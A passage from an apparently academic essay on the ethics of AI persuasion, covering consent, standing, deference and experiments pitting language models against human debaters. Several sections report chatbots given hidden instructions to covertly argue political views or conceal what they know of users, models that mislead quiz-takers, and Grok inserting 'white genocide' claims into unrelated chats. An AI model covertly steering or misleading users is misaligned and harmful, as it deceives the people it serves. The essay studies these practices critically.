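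Galley therefore replies to Tsai that people who give reasons can distrust the listener, convey that distrust and intrude to varying degrees. Peter would be much less objectionable if he thought Claire might have missed one useful article, offered it tentatively and listened to her case for philosophy. This shows that Peter's case includes several faults that persuasion need not have. It doesn't refute Tsai, who claims only that giving reasons can be paternalistic and also thinks the manner matters.

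Galley's duty forbids only a particular motive for silence, so David may still say nothing because Rebecca has six tables of football fans to serve, or because he would rather not argue with a stranger. Galley also excuses people who don't know enough to make the case, who think the two worldviews can't be reconciled, or who would suffer from engaging closely with repugnant opinions. One could also object that "paternalism" is the wrong word for what David does, since he isn't trying to do Rebecca any good. It might be simpler to say that he holds her in contempt.

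David's opinion of Rebecca is partly a prediction, so the experiments give him a further reason to reconsider it. They suggest that people who write off conspiracy believers as a group are mistaken as well as rude, though they don't show what Rebecca would do. A developer who makes a chatbot change the subject whenever someone mentions a hoax, on the grounds that such people can't reason, repeats David's mistake with every user. Galley has no objection if the developer does this because the model often gets its facts wrong.

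Galley is also wary of two gentler methods, appealing to what the listener already values and adopting a sympathetic manner to lower her guard, because both suggest that the speaker doubts she would respond to the reasons alone. This seems too harsh on ordinary friendliness, which people can show to someone whose judgement they trust completely. But the worry is fair when a deployer adds warmth purely as a technique. Deployers may have little reason to do so, since the model instructed only to inform people did just as well with much less warmth.

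### Alice's advice to Bertha

Distrust is only one of the things that can make influence wrong. Mitchell and Douglas list five features that philosophers have used to explain what is wrong with coercion, manipulation and similar methods:

1. It interferes with the person's autonomy.
2. It leads the person to make a mistake.
3. It treats the person as less than a moral or rational equal.
4. It harms the person.
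5. The influencer lacks the standing to influence the person in that way.

They assume that each of these features makes an act pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong unless a stronger reason justifies it. They argue that rational persuasion can have any of these features even when it meets all four of their conditions.

Philosophers most often discuss standing in connection with blame. A soldier may deserve blame for carrying out an immoral order, but the officer who gave the order is in no position to blame him. Mitchell and Douglas extend the idea to persuasion. In their example, Bertha has just discovered she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. She has always wanted children, though not yet, and has some moral qualms. Alice, an acquaintance, hears about this and has a firm opinion, with reasons Bertha would find convincing. Bertha hasn't asked for her advice.

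Alice may lack standing because of her timing. If Bertha has only just found out and has time to think, Alice makes it harder for her to decide by her own values and pushes her to start deliberating before she wants to. If Bertha has already decided and booked an appointment, Alice is too late. Mitchell and Douglas think this is even more disrespectful, because it implies that Bertha has made the wrong choice, not just that she might. It could also leave her anxious about her ability to make decisions in general.

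The relationship also matters. A close friend probably knows what Bertha cares about and which mistakes she tends to make, and offering unsolicited advice may be part of being a good friend. An acquaintance knows less, so she is more likely to argue Bertha into something that doesn't suit her. Mitchell and Douglas admit that they can't say exactly how close a friend must be, or how soon is too soon. Whether she is a close friend or an acquaintance, Alice would do better to present her reasons as suggestions and acknowledge that the choice is Bertha's.

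In a second version, Alice is an internet celebrity. Bertha has followed her for a long time and feels that she knows her, though Alice doesn't know Bertha exists. Bertha wants to think alone, but a social media site infers from her activity that she may be considering an abortion and shows her Alice's videos on the subject. The imagined friendship makes Bertha more likely to take the advice to heart, though Alice has even less standing to give it than in the first version. Someone who chats with the same language model every evening could easily be in Bertha's position. The deployer gains influence from the user's sense of closeness without gaining a friend's standing.

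Martin's case is different because whether people went to the Moon is a public question of fact, which a stranger may answer. It might still be awkward if a video site had recommended hoax films to Martin for years and then had its chatbot correct him. By analogy with the officer, the site would be in a poor position to blame him for believing them. But its part in misleading him is also a reason for it to correct him, so losing the standing to blame someone doesn't always mean losing the standing to persuade him.

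### Beliefs that people have reasons to keep

Political beliefs concern public questions, but they can be personal to people who have built friendships around them. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall (2024) argues that this creates a presumption against trying to change people's political beliefs, however good the reasons offered. The argument depends on two psychological assumptions.

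The first assumption is that people maintain many political beliefs largely for personal reasons unrelated to whether the beliefs are true. In an example Marshall takes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan, an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose her friends over the wrong opinion. The second assumption is that she or the people around her take the belief as a sign that she is good at judging evidence. Being told that you don't know what you are talking about hurts more when your belief is taken as such a sign. Marshall, who studies Kant, would mind hearing it about Kant much more than about baking.

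If both assumptions hold, Marshall thinks the persuader has three options, and each is disrespectful unless something defeats the presumption:

- She can ignore the personal reasons, which is insensitive, because the belief is doing something for the other person that he has a right to want.
- She can mention them openly, for example by telling him that he holds his view mainly to fit in with his friends. That is uncivil, because it attacks his opinion of himself as someone who follows the evidence.
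- She can take them into account without saying so, which is manipulative, because she conceals what she is doing and treats him as a mind to steer and not as a fellow reasoner.

Marshall's main example of the third option is a method that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested for reducing prejudice against transgender people and undocumented immigrants. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers exchange personal stories with voters and listen without judging them. The canvassers appear open-minded, but they have a conclusion in mind and don't tell voters that they have trained in a technique for lowering people's defences. Marshall thinks the danger to these groups may well justify the method. But a good result that only outweighs the disrespect still leaves something to apologise for, while fully informed consent can remove the disrespect altogether.

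The conspiracy experiments may seem to count against the first assumption. If Martin's belief mainly served his social life, it is surprising that facts about a flag weakened it within ten minutes. Marshall can reply that maintaining a belief includes choosing what to read and whom to spend time with, so Martin may respond well to evidence that he has spent thirty years not looking for. The assumption also seems truer of some believers than of others. Marshall's argument mainly concerns the people to whom a theory matters most, and the 2024 conversations had less effect on them.

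The charge of insensitivity is open to doubt. Marshall compares ignoring someone's personal reasons to throwing away the cardamom a cook was about to put in his soup, when he could have made a good soup without it. But unlike the cook, who loses his cardamom whether or not he agrees, Martin loses his belief only if he finds the answers convincing. Continuing to argue despite someone's visible distress seems more plausibly insensitive than merely arguing against a belief he would like to keep.

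On Marshall's account, the standard debunking dialogue is probably insensitive. The model asks Martin why he believes in the hoax but not what he would lose by giving it up, such as the friends he made on a hoax forum. The conversation is at least private, so it threatens his opinion of himself more than his reputation. The values version in the election-fraud experiments came closer to manipulation, because the model was instructed to hide that it had information about what each participant cared about. This version had no detectable benefit over giving information, so a deployer would lose little by avoiding it.

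Marshall suggests other ways of reducing the disrespect. One is to seek a smaller change of mind, for example by trying to show a climate sceptic only that there are some reasons to worry. Another is to talk without trying to change the person's mind. The blues musician Daryl Davis spent years talking with a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, at first only to understand him, and the man eventually left the Klan. A model instructed to persuade as effectively as possible can't sincerely use the second approach on its deployer's behalf.

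### What has the user asked for?

Most of these objections weaken if the listener has asked for the argument. Participants in the debunking experiments had only partly asked for it. They agreed to talk to an AI and described their theory to it, but in the standard version the researchers didn't tell them that the conversation was meant to change their minds. People who visit the public debunking website have more clearly asked for the argument.

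It is less clear what someone invites by opening a conversation with an ordinary assistant. If Martin writes "change my mind about the Moon landings", he wants a case against his view. If he asks why the flag ripples, he wants that explained, and it would be odd to leave out that the film is genuine. If he wants help with the seating plan for his hoax club's dinner, he hasn't asked for an argument about whether the club is right, though the chatbot could reasonably correct a false claim that he asks it to print on the invitations.

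Personal decisions call for more care. Suppose Bertha asks a chatbot how late in pregnancy a particular procedure is available. She has invited an answer to that question, but not a case for or against having an abortion. Even if she asks what she should do, Tsai's point about timing suggests that the chatbot should first help her work out what matters to her, unless she wants its view straight away.

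Asking for information also differs from asking to be persuaded. *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* distinguishes informing from persuading by what the communicator intends and whether the message pushes in a particular direction. By this test, a deployer can't turn persuasion into information just by changing the model's instructions. If it tells the model only to inform people because that lowers their belief in a claim as well as telling it to persuade them would, it still intends to persuade them. A user who asked for information could reasonably complain if he discovered this, even though a deployer with no such aim might have given him exactly the same facts.

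Even an explicit invitation to persuade someone has limits. Marshall imagines a man who sits behind a public booth with a sign saying the Moon landing was a hoax and inviting passers-by to change his mind. He can hardly complain if they try. But Marshall thinks a skilled persuader could wrong him by dismantling his whole worldview while ignoring signs that this was devastating him. He consented to an argument about the Moon landing and may not have realised how much else he could lose.

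In the 2024 experiments, the effect spread to theories the model hadn't mentioned, which makes it harder to say how much someone has invited a chatbot to challenge. If Martin gives up the Moon hoax and then starts to doubt what his friends told him about 9/11, the chatbot hasn't necessarily gone beyond what he asked for, since he may have reached that doubt on his own. It would be different if the chatbot used his question about the flag as an excuse to work through everything else he believed.

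He can also withdraw the invitation. If he says he has heard enough about Apollo, the chatbot should change the subject, even if it hasn't yet mentioned the reflectors.

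## What changes when the persuader knows more, writes faster and never tires?

Martin can stop the conversation whenever he likes, but while it lasts he is arguing with a system that can draw on far more material about Apollo than he will ever read, replies in under a second and never tires. The default view assumes that people can weigh a strong argument and reject it. That assumption comes from arguments between people, who take a minute or two to type a paragraph and eventually get tired.

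### Contests with expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in 2026 experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or a language model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

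The researchers recruited strong human opponents and tried to give them every chance to win. Besides ordinary members of the public, they included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue about, and the top performer in each group except the public won £1,000.

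| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Change in opinion (points, relative to control group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
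| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

The language models changed opinion by about 13 points. Of the people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Among the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, the researchers found nobody who reliably beat the models' average.

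The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with an interval of less than two points either way.

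This suggests that the AI's lead came mainly from how much it could write in the time. The slowed model still made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, while the coached debaters probably made four or five, yet it was no more persuasive. To match it, the debaters needed about 16 hours of paid preparation, half of it research and half coaching, on ten topics they had chosen themselves. The model needed no preparation and could presumably have argued just as well about thousands of other topics.

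The rules may also have exaggerated the gap in speed. Nobody could copy and paste, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign office with a file of prepared answers would reply faster than they did.

A fourth experiment tested whether the AI could also get people to give money away. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Relative to the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to explain what a donation achieves, raised it by 21.3 pence. People part easily with a pound they have just received, so this result is weak evidence about larger gifts. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor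 the AI had a detectable effect on donations.

Most of the change in political opinion had also disappeared when 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Knowing more

Someone who can't judge an argument has to defer to the speaker or guess. Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, describes a person who wants to eat more healthily and finds two camps arguing online, one for a high-fat diet and the other for a high-carbohydrate diet. They disagree about which blood marker is the better guide to health, LDL cholesterol or the ratio of triglycerides to HDL, and both can cite studies. She has no medical training, so she can't tell whose case is stronger and may side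 with whichever camp she hears first.

Marin points out that this would count as rational persuasion on Mitchell and Douglas's definition. Their third condition requires the viewer to change her mind on the strength of the reasons, and she does recognise that a study linking LDL cholesterol to heart disease is a reason to worry about LDL cholesterol. She can't compare it with the other camp's studies, but the definition doesn't require her to. She could change her diet for years because of the order in which she watched two videos.

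A chatbot that argued for one of the diets could explain the studies at her level and answer all her questions. She would understand that side's case much better but be hardly closer to knowing whether it was the stronger one.

Marin thinks she should stay agnostic about the blood markers and eat what her doctor recommends. As her view suggests, an obvious reply to worries about knowledgeable persuaders is that people consult experts because experts know more. If it were disrespectful to influence someone who knows much less than you, doctors would wrong nearly all their patients.

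The reply is good, but doctors differ from chatbots in other ways. A doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can ask a colleague for a second opinion. The patient also usually knows that he is trusting her judgement. Reading 300 words from a chatbot about triglycerides encourages him to judge the matter himself, and he may think he has done so even if he has simply trusted the chatbot. There is nothing wrong with deferring to an expert, but doing so without noticing is risky because the patient then has less reason to seek a second opinion.

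Galley discusses deference in reply to the philosopher Terry Price, who argues that persuasion can get people to adopt the persuader's judgement instead of deciding for themselves. Price contrasts persuasion with teaching, which gives students a chance to learn without pushing them towards a particular conclusion. The contrast fits ethics better than arithmetic, but it explains why people accept that a teacher knows much more than the class. A good teacher tries to reduce that gap, whereas a persuader can succeed without doing so.

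Galley thinks it is fine to defer to a botanist about how a plant responds to heavy metals, or to a petrol station attendant about the way to the main road. Deference is more troubling when the belief helps to shape who someone is, as beliefs about morality, family and careers often do. In one of Galley's examples, Jillian believes that she should go to medical school only because her father believes it. She has no reasons of her own to reflect on, so an important part of her life isn't really her own work.

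Galley explains what Jillian lacks using a distinction from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. If an exam asks you to prove a theorem, you have evidence that it is true, because examiners rarely ask for proofs of false theorems. McGrath calls this opaque evidence because it gives you no idea why the theorem is true, whereas a proof would be transparent evidence.

Martin has transparent evidence if he understands why a short exposure doesn't record stars, but only opaque evidence if he just concludes that the chatbot knows a lot about cameras. Opaque evidence may be good enough for a question about the 1969 moon landing. If Jillian asked a chatbot whether to become a doctor, it would matter much more that she understood its reasons and could say whether they were hers.

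Galley thinks that genuine rational persuasion can't aim at unthinking deference, because the persuader wants the other person to appreciate the reasons. Suppose Agnes gives her daughter Olivia a pile of scientific evidence against eating animal products. She doubts Olivia will see why it supports strict veganism, but doesn't care as long as Olivia becomes a vegan. Galley considers this closer to manipulation than persuasion. In another version, Agnes does want Olivia to understand but refuses to hear any counter-arguments. Olivia can still think for herself, but Agnes treats her as someone who can only receive reasons, not give them. Galley says this gives off an "authoritative air".

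A deployer who keeps whichever messages change the most minds resembles Agnes in the first version, because the deployer doesn't care whether anyone understands the messages. The second version is harder to apply. A chatbot will answer Olivia's counter-arguments for as long as she likes, so it doesn't seem closed to them. But if its instructions fix the conclusion, nothing she says will change what it argues for. The long exchange could make the discussion seem more open to her than it is.

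If Olivia defers even though Agnes wanted her to understand, Galley calls the deference inadvertent and doesn't blame Agnes. That seems fair to a mother talking to her daughter, but it is a weaker excuse for a deployer whose chatbot argues with a million people, because the deployer can predict that many of them won't be able to follow the argument and will defer.

### Writing faster

In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Suppose Martin needs two minutes to check a claim, enough to search for it and read a paragraph or two. Checking all 37 would take him 74 minutes, about five times as long as a 14-minute conversation. The slowed model's 12 claims would take 24 minutes. A coached debater's five would take ten minutes, so Martin could check them all before the conversation ended.

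Martin also has to read the messages. At 240 words a minute, six or seven replies of 294 words take about eight minutes. Even if he wrote nothing back, he would have six minutes left, enough to check three claims. In the 2025 political experiments, about 19% of the models' claims failed the researchers' fact-check, and at that rate about seven of the 37 would be wrong. If he picked three at random, he would have a 48% chance of finding at least one of the seven. Otherwise, all three would be true, and he might then trust the other 34 more than he should.

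These numbers can make his position look worse than it is, because he can check claims after the conversation and needn't check all of them. If his doubts about Apollo rest on the flag and the missing stars, only a few claims matter. Political questions are harder to check this way, because a decision about a tax or a railway can depend on a dozen considerations.

Speed helps a persuader find arguments as well as write them down. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, Wojtowicz (2024) models persuasion as a computational problem and proves that persuasive messages are hard to discover but easy to adopt once somebody else supplies them. Similarly, a sudoku can take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Discovering a persuasive message is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This would help explain why persuasion has always taken people so much work,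 and why a machine that can try out many arguments quickly has an advantage. A message that is easy to adopt can still be hard to verify. Someone who doubts the Moon landings can see at once that laser reflectors on the Moon would support the official story, but finding out whether they are there takes longer.

Not everyone finds the speed worrying. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that if facts persuade people, that is good news for human reasonableness. He has a point, since it would be more disturbing if the AI had won by flattery. But how good the news is also depends on whether the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

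Another suggested explanation for the AI's persuasiveness is that long, rapid messages give people less opportunity to think of objections. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if this were the main explanation, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, after five to ten months, about 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders'. This counts somewhat against the idea that the AI simply overwhelmed people, though so little of either effect remained that the comparison is imprecise.

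### Ignoring an argument one can't answer

Martin may reach a point where he can't answer the chatbot but still doesn't believe it. That can be reasonable, even if it looks stubborn. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Alexander (2019) recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky as a young man and finding him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them so devastating that he couldn't see how he had ever believed Velikovsky. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him too, and so on for several more rounds.

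Alexander escaped by reading other cranks, who each had apparently overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood can't be based on both the sinking of Atlantis and a shift in the Earth's path round the Sun, for instance. He had found all of these arguments convincing, and at least some had to be wrong, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say. If someone shows him a brilliant case against them, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

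His justification would also have protected Ruth from the bypass campaigner. If he finds false arguments in a field as convincing as true ones, then finding an argument convincing gives him no reason to change his mind.

Alexander admits that this policy has a drawback. People who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to end up believing Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is false. He uses the policy himself only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. More controversially, he thinks most uneducated people should use it far more widely, because otherwise almost any skilled talker could argue them into anything. David thought something similar about Rebecca in the diner, but he used his low opinion of her reasoning as an excuse not to talk to her, whereas Alexander recommends the policy to people for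 their own protection.

The policy also protects whatever a person already believes, which is the consensus among archaeologists for Alexander and the Moon hoax for Martin. Martin could reasonably say that a machine that can argue for anything has argued for the Moon landings, so he is no wiser. But he presumably came to believe in the hoax through films and forum posts that he couldn't check either. If he applied the policy consistently, he would discount those too and have little reason left to disagree with the astronomers.

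A deployer shouldn't assume that someone who stops answering the chatbot's arguments but still disagrees is being irrational. A person who says "I can't fault that, but I'm not convinced" may be making a sound judgement about his own limits. If the deployer has instructed the chatbot to treat this as one more objection to overcome, the chatbot will press hardest on the people with the best reason to be cautious.

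### Never tiring

A persuader who never tires can wear people down, as a child does by nagging for an ice cream. This probably made little difference in the 2026 contests, because the human persuaders often held several conversations in a row without becoming less effective, and participants could leave after two exchanges. Tirelessness could matter more over weeks. A canvasser who fails to persuade Martin on his doorstep goes on to the next house, but a chatbot he uses every day could easily bring up Apollo again tomorrow.

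Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) come closest to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end of the eight weeks some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

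One question was whether the government should pay every adult about $1,500 a month. Treating the answers as votes, the researchers estimate that eight weeks of covert argument shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant and only about a tenth the size of the open one.

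This is reassuring about hidden persuasion, but it is a weak test of wearing people down, because most participants encountered little persistence. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3% of its conversations with them. 40% of participants never encountered the argument, and the rest encountered it only a few times on average. When it did come up, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

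Repetition did not appear to help either. The effect did not grow across weekly surveys. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. Timing may explain part of the gap between 1 and 21 points, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times its overall size, though still under a third of the open one.

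In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved opinion about five times as far as the eight weeks of covert argument, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can work when people discuss the topic itself, but it is much less effective when slipped into advice about a household budget.

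A deployer who pushed harder would also be easier to catch. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about subjects such as baseball, and newspapers soon reported it. Even the restrained chatbot in the experiment made people slightly more likely to call it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the eight weeks, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week.

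None of these experiments had a chatbot argue openly with someone, accept a refusal, and try again the next evening. A proper test would have to distinguish people who had changed their minds from people who gave in because they had had enough, like the patient in the Norwegian hospital who consented to the spinal block. Researchers could ask them again a month after the attempts stopped, when anyone who had agreed only to be left alone would have no reason to keep agreeing.

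### Must an influence be easy to resist?

Philosophers commonly assume that influencing someone is permissible only if it doesn't control them. A related idea is that there is a pro tanto reason against any influence that the person can't easily resist. On the leading account, an influence is easily resistible if resisting it doesn't take too much effort. This account would explain what is wrong with nagging, and it also seems to count against a chatbot that makes more claims than anyone can check.

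*Rational Persuasion, Effort and ‘Easy Resistibility’* (2025) argues that if resistibility is measured by effort, even standard examples of rational persuasion aren't easily resistible. Suppose a man thinks he has sprained his wrist, and a doctor shows him an X-ray of the broken bone. He could keep believing in the sprain only by convincing himself that the hospital had mixed up the pictures or that the machine was faulty, which would take a lot of effort. He could easily dismiss a feeble argument for the same conclusion. A test based on effort therefore condemns good arguments more readily than bad ones.

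The man can still refuse a plaster cast, so the X-ray doesn't control what he does. Someone could defend the test this way, but the defense doesn't help much with persuasion that aims only at a belief, since Martin can refuse only the conclusion that people went to the Moon.

It may be better to ask whether the listener could have resisted if the reasons had been bad. An X-ray showing a broken wrist does well on this test, since an unbroken wrist would have looked different. Nagging does badly because it works as well for a foolish request as for a sensible one. The test sets no limit on how powerful an argument may be, provided that its power depends on its being a good argument.

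By this standard, language models have a mixed record. Claude misled people in the quiz experiments at least as effectively as it helped them, and models have argued for conspiracy theories about as successfully as against them. But people became harder to mislead as the quiz went on, and instructing models to be accurate weakened their arguments for conspiracy theories much more than their arguments against them.

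The patient with the X-ray probably can't read it, and he would have believed the doctor if she had shown him somebody else's. He is protected because doctors rarely show patients the wrong X-ray and a colleague would be likely to notice. Whether a person can resist a bad argument therefore depends partly on who else is checking. The same 37 claims could be acceptable from a service that independent experts regularly audit, but worrying from one that nobody audits.

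### Vigilance and the option of leaving

People also have some protection of their own. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that because humans depend so heavily on what others tell them, they have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Mercier builds on this idea in *Not Born Yesterday* to argue that the public is not gullible. He says people use a variety of cues to decide whom and what to believe, so they stay on guard against harmful beliefs but can still be persuaded by good evidence. According to 80,000 Hours, Mercier also claims that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers find mass persuasion very difficult.

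The eight-week experiment fits this view well, because users hardly changed their opinions and some noticed that the chatbot had an agenda. The 2026 contests fit it less well. Participants shifted their opinions by 13 points on average in 15 minutes, and they could barely tell which partners were making false claims.

Vigilance may work less well with language models because the usual cues are less reliable. A person who can answer every question at once, with dates and figures, has normally studied the subject. If she stays patient through an hour of objections, she probably cares whether the listener understands. A model can do both for whichever side its deployer picks. People may learn to adjust for this, as they did to some extent in the quiz, but there they had a series of questions over which to notice that Claude was sometimes wrong.

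It is also usually easier to leave a conversation with a chatbot than one with a person face to face. In the 2026 contests, though, people typically stayed for about six exchanges, and they stayed longer with the AI than with the coached debaters. They were paid for their time, so people at home might well give up sooner. Leaving is a good defence against persistence, but it does little to protect someone who enjoys the conversation and doesn't know anything is wrong with it.

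Martin could instead ask another company's model to argue for the other side. If it makes as many claims as the first, he will have 74 to check instead of 37. But the second model can also check the first one's messages for doubtful claims. The researchers did something similar, using an automated system to pick out each persuader's factual claims and check them against the web. Martin would still have to decide which model to believe when they disagreed, but he would have only a few disputed claims to look into, and ten minutes might be enough.

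## Does it matter that the persuader is a machine with no stake in the truth?

A language model can argue to one user that the Moon landings happened and to the next that they were faked. It has no reputation to lose if it is wrong and, many philosophers think, no beliefs of its own to defend. It may even be a mistake to call it a persuader, because people persuade each other on purpose, and a model may have no purposes.

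### Who is persuading Martin?

One way round this is to drop intention from the definition. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote a definition of AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems change their users' beliefs. That seems too broad. An assistant that tells Martin his train leaves at 9.10, not 9.20, changes his belief, but nobody would say it had persuaded him.

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, considers it unpromising to argue that models have intentions. McKenna prefers to treat AI as a technology of persuasion, like radio or television, an idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. When a politician speaks on the radio, the politician is the one persuading listeners, not the transmitter. On this view, whoever uses a model to persuade people is likewise the persuader.

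This fits the debunking experiments, even though the researchers didn't know beforehand which theories people would describe or what the model would say about them. McKenna thinks it is enough that the deployer intends people to change their minds because of some reasons the model gives them. That seems right, since a party leader who sends out canvassers without a script is still trying to persuade the voters they meet.

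An ordinary chat is a harder case. Suppose Ruth asks a general assistant about the bypass. Nobody has told it to take a side, but she comes away in favour. McKenna tentatively gives the same answer for deployers who don't know which attitude people will end up with. But McKenna also says elsewhere that persuasion is directional, meaning that the persuader tries to move someone's attitude a particular way, and the company behind the assistant had no view about the bypass. An encyclopedia's publisher also hopes that readers will form beliefs for good reasons, but doesn't try to persuade them of anything in particular. It is more accurate to say that the company influenced Ruth without persuading her.

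That influence could still be lopsided. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) points out that systems may persuade people in practice even if nobody designed them to. If training happened to leave the assistant slightly in favour of new roads, the assistant would push everyone who asked in the same direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar puzzle about algorithms that learn to manipulate people. One solution is to trace the manipulation back to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. By the same reasoning, a company could be at fault for a slant it never intended but could have found by testing.

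Martin could also choose the conclusion himself, by asking an ordinary assistant to change his mind about the Moon landings. Since he would be both the deployer and the audience, he could hardly complain that somebody else had pushed him towards it, though he could complain if the model made things up.

### Is it irrational to be persuaded by a machine?

McKenna examines four arguments for worrying about persuasive AI. All four assume that the deployer is not deceitful and that the model gives genuine reasons for its conclusion. According to one, it is irrational to change your mind because of what an AI tells you.

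McKenna rejects this. Suppose a chatbot gives someone good arguments for lower taxes, and after thinking them over she becomes less sure that the rich should pay more. She has responded to evidence, which is what a rational person does.

The objection that a model has no stake in the truth looks stronger when the person being persuaded can't check the evidence. Most people have to take figures about tax and growth on trust, so they judge an argument partly by who is giving it. McKenna replies that people also lie, obscure things and make mistakes, so the objection counts against AI only if models are much less reliable than human speakers. A well-informed, trustworthy friend may be a better guide to the fall of Gaddafi than a chatbot, but a badly informed friend is a worse one, and few people have an expert friend for every subject. Nor can most people work everything out alone. Doing so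 may bring deeper understanding, but McKenna doubts that it makes a belief more rational.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people, perhaps without becoming reliably truthful. A convincing argument would then be a poor sign that its conclusion was true, and people would have less reason to trust any belief they had formed through argument.

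Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose Ruth can find a convincing argument for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If she starts out undecided about a claim, finding a convincing argument for it should raise her confidence from 50% to 80%. Now suppose machines can write convincing arguments for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Finding one should now raise her confidence only to about 51%. She would be in the same position on every subject that Alexander was in with ancient history.

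The conspiracy experiments suggest that things are not yet that bad, at least when a model has instructions to be accurate. But that helps Ruth only if she knows what instructions the model has.

### Hearing the other side

McKenna names another argument after Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty*: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." This is a lot to ask of an individual, since few people could set out the case against every opinion they hold. It would be more serious if nobody in a society could. Somebody used to have to read a book to summarise it, but a model can now produce the summary without anyone having read the source. A pessimist might expect people eventually to lose the ability to construct and assess arguments, and to be left with what Mill called dead dogmas, opinions they repeat without being able to justify them.

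McKenna is unsure whether people will stop examining evidence for themselves just because a machine can summarise it. The prediction looks alarmist, because it isn't clear why they would. But McKenna has no doubt that getting a usable summary of a huge body of information in minutes is a momentous change. Its effects may be as hard to foresee as those of writing once were.

Models could also help people to meet Mill's standard. Ruth can ask for the best case against the bypass and have it in seconds. But Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believed them and would defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. A model can put the case against the bypass as forcefully as any opponent without itself opposing the bypass. If Ruth talks to a farmer whose land the road would cut in two, she learns things about his fields that may not be written down anywhere.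 She also learns how much the road matters to him, which is relevant to whether the council should build it.

### Arguing without a stake

The farmer has a stake in the argument. McKenna points out that human persuaders usually do, because they either believe what they are arguing or have to look as if they do. A model doesn't need to do either, and will write an argument that eating meat is wrong and, a moment later, one that it isn't.

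McKenna compares this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, because the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A student who fills an essay with dates she hasn't checked may get them all right, but she gives her teacher the false impression that she was trying to.

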